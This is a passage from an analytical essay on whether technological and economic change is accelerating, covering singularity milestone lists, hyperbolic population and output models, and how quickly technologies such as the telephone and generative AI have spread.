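The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, presents both the pattern and a reason to distrust it. His list of events in human history counts backward from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes. Modern humans began to spread from Africa at 512 lifetimes. Agriculture came at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, the ancient Greeks at 32, and so on down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime, in 2000. Because r is exactly one half, the list follows the formula 2/(2040 − t). Schmidhuber allows an error of about 10% on each date. Together, these windows cover more than a quarter of the years on his timeline, so it is not hard to find something important in each.

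He then asks whether such lists merely reflect how people remember. Perhaps individuals and societies give equal memory to intervals that double in length as they go back. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago would then get only as much space as the period from two to four lifetimes ago, and most of its events would be left out. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. From these halving gaps, the historian could have concluded that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber also discloses that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence himself, so he may be inclined to find patterns that converge within his lifetime.

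### Extending the chart to the present

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about 30 years before Kurzweil's book came out. Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

The derivation explains this result, because Kurzweil measured time backward from the present. The present therefore takes the place of t*, and each gap is about half the age of the milestone that begins it. On this pattern, a milestone two weeks old would be followed by another one week later. Extending such a chart always puts the singularity on the day the chart is made.

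Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that one can't validly extend a line when the time axis is logarithmic. When the writer Kevin Kelly took up Drum's extension, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called it "utterly invalid". He wrote that the charts show only that acceleration has occurred, and that projecting a trend requires an ordinary time axis, as in his chart of how long people took to adopt new devices. He is right about the axis, but this means the "Countdown to Singularity" chart supports only a claim about the past and can't predict a singularity. The selection of events alone could also produce the same chart.

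### What would count against selection

Selection can't be the whole explanation. If people had built cities 200,000 years ago, archaeologists would have found evidence of it, and stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years. Technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. It is less clear whether the lists can show how the pace changed over time, especially whether it kept rising through the last few centuries.

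Korotayev says he had serious doubts about the lists at first, including many of their dates and choices. He began to take them seriously when he saw that two people with different sources had produced almost the same formula. This is good evidence that neither list is arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out a shared habit of spacing events evenly on a logarithmic timeline, which gives a power of 1 whatever the events are. The end dates are close together because both compilers worked within a few years of 2000. The constants are similar because the lists have similar numbers of entries for the time they cover. Modis set out to name the 25 most important events in the history of the universe, and 25 entries spaced evenly on that logarithmic timeline would give a constant of about 1.8.

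Lists from different periods would be a better test than lists from different countries. Selection could hardly explain it if careful compilers in 1600, 1800 and 1900 had all produced lists pointing to about 2030, but it would be the obvious explanation if each list pointed to its own century. There is little evidence of this kind, but Korotayev mentions one early case. In 1909 Henry Adams calculated a singularity date from human history in two ways, and got 1921 and 2025. The first date is only 12 years after he wrote, as we would expect from selection, but the second is very close to the dates from modern lists.

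Another test would use a measure that no compiler had selected, such as world population. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev reports, found that population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's milestones and the next, roughly the same factor by which the gaps shrank. But population itself grew roughly hyperbolically until the early 1970s, with an end date also near 2027. Any list of events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline ending at that date would show the same match, even if the events were trivial. The match therefore doesn't independently confirm Panov's pattern, and population is better treated as separate evidence about growth.

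Modis has raised the memory objection against his own work. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) quotes his 2012 account of being told to add Facebook to the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered then whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He now answers that the very greatest milestones should be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten one. This addresses forgetting fairly well, but not the risk of overrating the present, which matters because his latest milestone now reads "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

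### Forecasts that have come due

The lists have also been used to make forecasts, some of which can now be checked. In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the milestones. Under the S-curve, milestones would gradually become rarer. The S-curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, but by 2006 he thought the uncertainties were too large to take these fits seriously.

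The exponential curve predicted the next three milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve predicted the next one for around 2033. Modis (2020), updating *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* added two more dates from the exponential, 2020 and 2021, and again found no milestone.

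The exponential curve clearly failed as a forecast. Its future gaps add up to only about 25 years from 1995, so it implied infinitely many breakthroughs on the scale of the internet by about 2020. This is evidence against extending the curve, but it doesn't count against past acceleration.

Korotayev's formula allows more time. Starting from 1995, it implies milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. CRISPR gene editing and the neural network AlexNet, both from 2012, could count as the first, and mRNA vaccines as the second. People can disagree about whether these are as important as the printing press, so it is hard to say that the formula has failed before its end date.

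In 2025 Modis decided that a milestone had appeared after all with the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considers comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than he had forecast, and he now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) gives roughly the same dates. He suggests that the next milestone will combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and that it will add less complexity than AI.

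The S-curve's forecast was somewhat closer than the exponential's. AI came 28 years after the internet, while the S-curve predicted a gap of about 38 years and the exponential about 13. Modis had also named AI as a likely part of the 2033 milestone before ChatGPT existed. But he chooses milestones by his own judgment, without a rule set in advance. If he had counted smartphones and social media as a separate milestone around 2008, the exponential's first forecast would have been accurate.

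Besides having a different last entry from the old list, the new one covers only human history, in 14 milestones, and puts the taming of fire at 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. One of its sources is a list of 25 events from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. He credits four scientists, two of them laureates, with additions, but they had seen his list first and suggested only one or two events each.

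The new dates don't show a slowdown yet either. The last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years, so by Modis's measure the internet added more complexity than anything before it. The 2002 curve peaked around 1990, but the midpoint of the 2025 curve is around 2016, three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI. Both times Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve, which has to decline eventually. His formula can't calculate AI's complexity until the next milestone arrives, so his forecast of decline will remain untested until about 2050.

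### The end date as a turning point

Korotayev also expects a slowdown, although his formula taken literally implies the opposite. He sees no reason to think that technology will speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2029. He thinks a singularity date marks roughly when an accelerating trend starts to slow. His main precedent is world population, which followed the same kind of formula for centuries. It then began to grow more slowly than the formula predicted, decades before the date when the formula would have made it infinite. He thinks that technological and social change began to slow similarly some decades ago. Panov also studied a slowdown in science and technology after calculating his singularity date.

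The hyperbolic trend can't continue forever, but when it ends, the pace of breakthroughs could either fall or level off at a rate much higher than today's. A list of past milestones is consistent with both outcomes. Korotayev's argument for a fall relies on population and economic output, which statisticians can measure without deciding which inventions were major.

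## Did growth speed up over the past ten thousand years, and did it stop speeding up?

For most of history, population was a rough measure of technology, because better tools and crops mainly increased the number of people and did little to make them richer. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) compiled estimates of world population going back a million years. The growth rates below are averages calculated from his figures.

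| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.125 to 4 | 0.0004% | 198,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 15,500 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 1,200 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 570 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 |
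| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.54% | 130 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.87% | 79 |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 37 |

Growth sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, although it was slower in the first millennium AD than in the thousand years before. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

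Estimates of world output follow much the same pattern as population until about 1800, largely because economists derived them from the population figures. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population series with estimates of income per person. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. It reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output therefore grew on average by about 0.05% a year before 1820 and 2.3% a year afterward.

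The early population estimates are very uncertain. Most of Kremer's come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Other series offer little independent support. The economist Angus Maddison also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Sources that do differ can be very far apart. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main series has 7 million people and another series he reprints has 86.5 million. For AD 1, the estimates in his paper range from 133 million to 300 million.

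### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster's group supposed that humans, who can communicate and cooperate, might do the opposite. Their best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

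where N is population and t the calendar year. Because the power is almost exactly 1, this is hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes about half the time left until the singularity date. That date was Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that they weren't entirely serious.

The formula held up for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. By then the growth rate was only about half the 3% a year that the formula implies, but population had earlier run slightly above the curve and took time to fall behind. For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion people, while the real number was about 7.8 billion. The predicted doomsday date passed last month,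 when the population was about 8.3 billion.

### From people to ideas and back

Kremer explained why population might have followed such a curve. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. The first half of this loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Inventing the plow takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large should improve its technology twice as fast.

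Let A be the level of technology, p the population and Y output. The amount of land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less:

Y = A·p^b

where b is between 0 and 1. Output per person is then A/p^(1−b). The economist Thomas Malthus argued that population grows whenever income rises above subsistence, until income falls back. If income per person always returns to the same level, p^(1−b) must rise in step with A, so

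growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − b)

With b at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The assumption about ideas is

growth rate of A = g·p

where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of p = (g/(1 − b))·p

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic. This result requires both the assumption that more people improve technology faster and the assumption that better technology supports more people. With a fixed population, technology would improve at a constant rate, and if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially.

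Separate evidence supports the Malthusian half. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before the industrial era and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations, but not to significantly richer ones.

The idea half looks too generous, since it assumes that a given number of people can always raise technology by the same percentage. Kremer therefore also used a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

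dA/dt = g·p^m·A^q

Here m describes how research output rises with the number of people, and q describes how much existing technology helps produce new technology. When q is below 1, technology grows at a falling rate if the population is constant. Under the Malthusian assumption, the population growth rate is then proportional to p raised to the power m − (1 − b)(1 − q). If existing technology gives no help (q = 0), m is 1, and b is two-thirds, that power is two-thirds. Growth still accelerates in this case because each improvement in technology adds potential inventors.

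Kremer tested the simple version on 37 periods since one million BC. Population grew about half a percentage point faster per year for each extra billion people, consistent with the model. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. But most of that variation comes from the modern periods, so this is weak evidence about what happened before 1500.

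### Regions that lost contact

The end of the last ice age provides a better test of the mechanism. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, which then had almost no contact with each other until after 1492. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions' population densities around 1500, then set the level of inventiveness in the model so that it matched the Old World's density exactly.

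| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farms and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or polished stone tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to size, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

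This is good evidence that population size matters, though it comes from only five places. Larger landmasses also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would help their inhabitants regardless of how many inventors they had. The model also fits the numbers poorly. It puts the Americas at less than a sixth of their estimated population density, and matching the Old World required a value of g/(1 − b) about six times as high as the value from world population data. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and limited contact across the Sahara. The test also can't show whether growth within each region accelerated smoothly.

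### One curve or several eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes instead that the economy switched between a few constant growth rates. It describes world output since two million BC with three modes of exponential growth. In the 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which took over around 4900 BC. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. To explain the switches, Hanson supposes that a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy is large or dense enough.

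This model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for a hyperbola that went to infinity in 2004. But it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, so we would expect it to fit more closely. It has also predicted growth poorly since then. Hanson's industrial mode blends in so gradually that it overtakes farming only in 2020, when the model implies overall growth of about 5.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year.

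Roodman returned to a single curve but added random shocks whose effects carry forward. Apart from those shocks, the growth rate of output in the model is proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and accelerates if B is greater than 0. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by nearly half. When the fitted model is run forward from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either side.

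That range reflects how precisely Roodman could estimate the median, not how far random shocks could move the actual date, and it leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and then simulating the next observation. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above the model's predictions. All four observations since 1990 were below them. The curve thus doesn't capture how suddenly growth rose in the Industrial Revolution or how steady it has been recently. Simply extending the curve puts output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would have required growth of more than 10% a year from 2019. Actual growth since then has averaged around 3%.

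Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, goes much further and denies that the Industrial Revolution changed the trajectory at all. Nielsen argues that world output followed one hyperbola from AD 1000 to about 1955, then moved to a slower and roughly exponential path. The evidence is a chart of one divided by output, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. But the chart squeezes everything after 1820 into a narrow strip at the bottom, where even a large departure from the line would be hard to see. Roodman's simulations are a fairer test, and they show a break.

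### Garfinkel's objection

Garfinkel accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The dispute is about whether growth was already accelerating in the thousands of years before, as it should have been if Kremer's loop was at work. A one-off transition from farming to industry would explain the modern rise equally well without any earlier acceleration.

Using population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated the power that links the growth rate to population at roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which would mean exponential growth at a constant rate. Roodman replied in the comments that any value above 0 still produces a singularity, so rejecting 1 doesn't rule one out. Garfinkel puts little weight on the regression because the data are poor.

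Whether population growth sped up or slowed down during the farming era depends on the population in AD 1, which is uncertain. On Kremer's main figures, growth rose from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061% between AD 1 and 1500. The midpoints of the demographer John Durand's estimates are 300 million people for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those figures and the same starting population, growth fell from 0.043% to 0.035% a year.

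Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel, agreed that this part of the record is too noisy to use. He still favored continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer assumptions and because growth has risen over several centuries since 1500, which does not fit well with a switch between two fixed rates. Garfinkel answered that a transition could easily take a few centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas boosted population after 1500 in a way unlikely to recur. Industrial economies also differ from farming ones in many ways, including energy sources, schooling and organized research. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely unless something made them all change together.

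Garfinkel concluded that the two accounts are about equally plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written by an advocate of the loop, also calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. That seems right. Acceleration between eras is beyond serious doubt. If technology before 1500 improved at about a third of the rate of population growth, as Kremer's model with b at two-thirds implies, it improved by around 0.02% a year, compared with 1% or 2% in modern times. We don't know whether it also accelerated within the farming era.

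### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population catches up with technology immediately. But people can have only so many children, so as technology improved faster, population growth fell behind and income per person began to rise.

At first, higher incomes meant that more children survived. Later, as incomes kept rising, parents had fewer children. Kremer lists several likely reasons: higher wages mean parents give up more income when they spend time raising children, parents spend more on each child's education, and women's earning power rises. After this change, known as the demographic transition, extra output mostly makes people richer and no longer produces more inventors by raising the birth rate.

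Jones's equation shows what happens next. Dividing it by A gives

growth rate of A = g·p^m/A^(1−q)

For this to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If population grows at a steady rate n, that requires

growth rate of A = m·n/(1 − q)

Kremer found that m = 1.2 and q = 0.4 fit both periods. While population depends on technology, these values make population's growth rate proportional to its size. Once population grows at 1% a year independently of technology, they make technology grow at 1.2 × 1%/0.6, or 2% a year. So the way people produce ideas need not have changed between the two periods. Because Kremer chose the values to produce these results, the fit shows that the explanation is consistent but doesn't test it.

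It does match what happened to income at the frontier, meaning in the most advanced economies. Kremer puts growth in income per person at about 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% by its end. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that frontier income per person has since grown at a steady rate for 150 years, even though world output had been accelerating for 10,000. A related post by Davidson, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, points out that if each new idea takes more effort than the last, one shouldn't expect growth to have risen since 1880. (Whether productivity growth has slowed since the 1970s is a separate question.)

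World output kept accelerating for longer than frontier income, partly because population growth did not peak until 1968. Growth in poorer countries such as China has also kept world output rising quickly, but much of that growth comes from adopting existing technology and must slow as they catch up. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), world output rose by less than $10 billion a century in the Iron Age, and by that much every three days when the paper was written. Absolute gains keep rising even at a roughly constant growth rate, so larger gains do not by themselves show that growth is accelerating.

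### Extending the record forward

Any singularity date taken from these series rests on the assumption that extra output still leads to faster growth, as it did when it fed more people, so 2047 is a poor forecast. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He points out that inventions take time to spread, and that when he added natural resources to a related model, explosive growth used them up and ended in collapse. He takes the date as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than standard theory suggests. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) keeps the median of 2047 but grants that a reasonable forecast based on present conditions would be growth of 2.5% a year or less, as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

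The outlook is worse under Jones's equation. If n falls to zero and nothing replaces the missing inventors, the growth rate of technology gradually falls toward zero too. Countries can delay this by moving more of their people into research, but only until they have no more people to move.

The record is also a reason not to assume that 2% growth is permanent, since growth has been that fast for less than two centuries. Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones and estimated that the economy would then double every one to three weeks. By the same method, the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. Two or three past transitions are too few to date another, or even to show that one will happen.

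The old feedback would resume only if higher output again increased the number of minds working on new ideas. Birth rates make that unlikely for humans. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions an exception, machine intelligence that can substitute for human labor.

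## Do new technologies spread faster than old ones did?

World output depends on the technology people use, which can lag decades behind what inventors have made. If that delay shrank, people would experience faster change even if inventors worked at the same pace. According to a popular comparison, the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users, while recent products took a few months, which would suggest that the delay has shrunk enormously.

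### The telephone and the chatbot

The time a technology takes to reach 50 million users is a poor measure of how fast it spreads, because the population has grown. The United States had about 46 million people when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, so it would have had fewer than 50 million users even if every American had owned one. Fifty million was 3.6% of the world's population of about 1.4 billion at the time. The same share today would be about 300 million.

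A fairer comparison uses the share of one country's population. By 1920, 44 years after the telephone's patent, 35% of US households had one. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in August 2024. That was 21 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Measured from these dates, AI spread about 25 times as fast as the telephone.

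But this comparison counts from an invention for the telephone (Bell's patent) and from a product launch for chatbots (ChatGPT's). The difference hardly matters for the telephone, because Bell's company was renting telephones out by 1877, but it matters a great deal for chatbots. The first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, dates from 1966, and counting from then, chatbots took 58 years to reach a comparable share of Americans, longer than the telephone took. One can object that ELIZA was a simple program with almost nothing in common with ChatGPT, and count instead from 2017, when researchers at Google published the network design that ChatGPT uses, which gives seven years.

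Comparisons between recent products have the same problem. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed a billion active users less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, and that Facebook took six years. Six years is right if the count starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. Counting from its launch at Harvard in 2004, Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion people visiting at least once a month.

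"Use" also means different things for different technologies. A telephone company had to run a wire to each new customer, who then paid for the service and could call only other people with telephones. A ChatGPT user opens a free account on a phone or computer bought for other reasons, and ChatGPT works just as well if nobody else uses it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million subscribers. Counting only paying customers, as with the telephone, would exclude about 17 of every 18 of its users.

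### Estimating when a technology arrived

Economists have tried to make such comparisons consistent by estimating adoption lags. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. For most of these technologies, no one recorded when each country first used them. The surviving data are yearly quantities, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of arrival from the shape of the curve these quantities follow over time.

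Their model treats a technology as a growing family of versions, such as successive models of tractor. When a country has only a few versions, each new one adds a lot to what the technology can do, and later ones add less. Use therefore rises steeply at first and then flattens. In simplified form,

log(use) = a + b·t + c·log(t − T) + effects of income

where t is the calendar year, T is the year of adoption, and a, b and c are constants. The third term adds c/(t − T) to the yearly growth of use. Ten years after adoption that is c/10, and after 50 years it is only c/50. A curve that is still flattening quickly therefore points to recent adoption.

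Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and *c* from US data, assumed they were the same everywhere, and chose the *T* that best fit each country's curve. The lag is *T* minus the year of invention. Because *a* can differ between countries, a country that uses little of a technology does not automatically look like a late adopter.

Steam and motor ships are dated from a patent of 1788, and their estimated adoption years are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates summarize a country's whole path of adoption, not the arrival of its first steamship. Japanese companies, for example, were already running steamships in the 1870s. Some of the dates are rough. The model accounts for only 14% of the variation in Japan's tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed most of the Japanese merchant fleet.

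The study had enough data to estimate lags for 1,278 country-technology pairs and kept 836 of the estimates. Most of the rejected ones implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Among those kept, the average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years and the median was 35. In the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010, the average is 45 years.

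### Have the lags shrunk?

Comin and Hobijn found that for each decade later a technology was invented, countries took 4.3 fewer years, on average, to adopt it. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Their earlier study had instead concluded that diffusion sped up markedly after the Second World War, as countries became more alike in education, government and openness to trade.

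*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applies a later version of the method to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and green energy. The table gives some of its averages.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | What the data count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | goods carried |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | telephone lines |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | cars in use |
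| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 | distance flown |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | electricity generated |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | cars in use |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | cellphones |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | people online |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | people within range |

The fall in adoption lags from railways to aviation is fairly certain, because the data cover a century or more after each invention. The very short lags of recent technologies are less certain, because Comin and Hobijn's data ended in 2003 and they needed more than ten years of figures for each country. The study could not include a country that got the internet 25 years after its invention, but it could include one that got steamships after 170 years. Some of the measured decline therefore comes from leaving out the slowest adopters of new technologies.

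The evidence for a recent speed-up is weaker still. Fink and colleagues found that lags shrank by 0.9% for each later year of invention before 1990, and by 5.7% after it. But the only technologies in the later period are the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network. The data for these networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people with no phone. The average lags of eight, seven and two years are also within a year of the gap between each network's invention and the start of its data. Similarly, electric cars have a lag of 37 years, and their data begin 37 years after the chosen invention date. The estimates may therefore partly reflect when data collection began.

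Treating each generation of a technology as a separate invention also shortens the lag. A two-year lag for 4G, counted from 2009, means a typical country adopted it in 2011. Someone who regards 4G as an improved cellphone would count from 1973 and get 38 years. Electric cars were invented in the nineteenth century, so counting from 1973 makes their lag look short.

Expensive equipment can still spread slowly. Solar power's lag is longer than the telephone's, although Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell 78 years after Bell patented the telephone. Solar panels have to compete with existing power stations, and for decades they were much too expensive to do so. But adoption can also speed up in heavy industry, as it did in steelmaking. The average lag was 66 years for the processes of the 1850s, 48 for the electric furnace of 1907 and 14 for the oxygen furnace of 1950. These averages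 leave out countries without steel mills, which makes the newer furnaces appear to have spread faster, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

### How much countries use what they adopt

A technology can reach a country quickly and still be little used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated time of arrival from intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a curve of a technology's use over time, late arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. After adjusting for income and arrival date, they took the remaining difference in height between countries' curves as the difference in intensity.

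Adoption lags fell faster in poorer countries than in rich ones, by about 1.1% for each later year of invention outside the West and 0.8% in Western countries, so the gap in arrival times narrowed. But the gap in intensity of use widened. The fitted trend puts non-Western use at 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and at about 24% for one invented in 1983. The average over all technologies and countries in the study was 47%.

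Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found instead that the gap between countries' use of a typical technology closes by about 4% a year. The results are compatible, because a country that starts late can catch up for decades and still settle at a lower level of use. That level matters a great deal for living standards. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in adoption account for about three-quarters of that increase, and that intensity mattered most in the twentieth century.

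Mobile networks look like an exception. Fink and colleagues estimate that the intensity of 4G in developing economies is 135% of the level in advanced ones. But a mast brings everyone in a village within range whether or not they can afford a phone, so this figure is better evidence of where companies have built networks than of how people use them.

### AI so far

Generative AI has gained users very quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, or about one in seven people alive, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. No one can yet calculate a comparable adoption lag, because Comin and Hobijn's method requires more than ten yearly observations, which ChatGPT will not have until the 2030s.

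Businesses present a different picture. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, found that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Estimates of how many firms have adopted it vary widely:

| Source | Date | Firms counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | End of 2025 | US firms that have adopted AI | about 18% |
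| Executive survey | Early 2026 | US, UK, German and Australian firms that actively use AI | 69% |
| Payment data | September 2026 | Businesses that pay for an AI product | over 50% |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), another Federal Reserve publication, gives the Census figure, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the executive survey. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives the share of firms that pay for AI. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company whose customers may be keener on new technology than the average firm. A few months of growth can't explain the gap between 18% and 69%. The choice of firms and the wording of the question probably matter more. A business with one paid account can also count as an adopter, just as one that has reorganized its work around AI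 does.

Hours of use are more informative than the share of people who use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers in many occupations use it, but fewer than half do in most occupations and tasks. The paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow", and *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses the same words about a survey of US executives. Light use is one plausible reason Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on productivity so far.

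### Faster spread without faster invention

A lag starts at the moment of invention, so its length doesn't show how often inventions occur. People still often treat shorter lags as evidence that technology itself is speeding up. The Foresight Institute, for example, shared a news report on Comin and Hobijn's study as part of the debate over whether technological change is accelerating.

Shrinking lags between invention and adoption can still make inventions seem more frequent. Suppose inventors produce one major technology every ten years, and each takes 4.3 years less to reach users than the last. The first, invented in year 0, takes 47 years. The next, invented in year 10, takes 42.7 years and arrives in year 52.7, which is 5.7 years after the first. While lags keep shrinking at this rate, new technologies reach users 1.75 times as often as inventors produce them. Once lags stop shrinking,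 arrivals go back to one every ten years. Lags can't fall below zero, so little of this effect remains for products that spread as quickly as the internet, though solar panels and electric cars have more room to speed up.

ChatGPT spread quickly mostly because it was cheap to distribute. Phone makers, network operators and data-center owners had spent decades building what it runs on, so OpenAI could add a user without laying a cable or delivering a machine. The same program would have reached very few people in 1990. Existing digital networks can't be the whole explanation for shorter lags, though, since the oxygen furnace spread quickly among steelmakers without them. But faster adoption of an existing invention, whether a chatbot or a furnace, does not show that the next one will be invented any sooner.

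Faster spread could speed up invention by getting new tools to researchers sooner and by earning companies money for further research. To know whether it has, we would have to measure what researchers produce, because the number of people using their inventions could keep rising even if invention slowed down.

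## Are the great inventions behind us?

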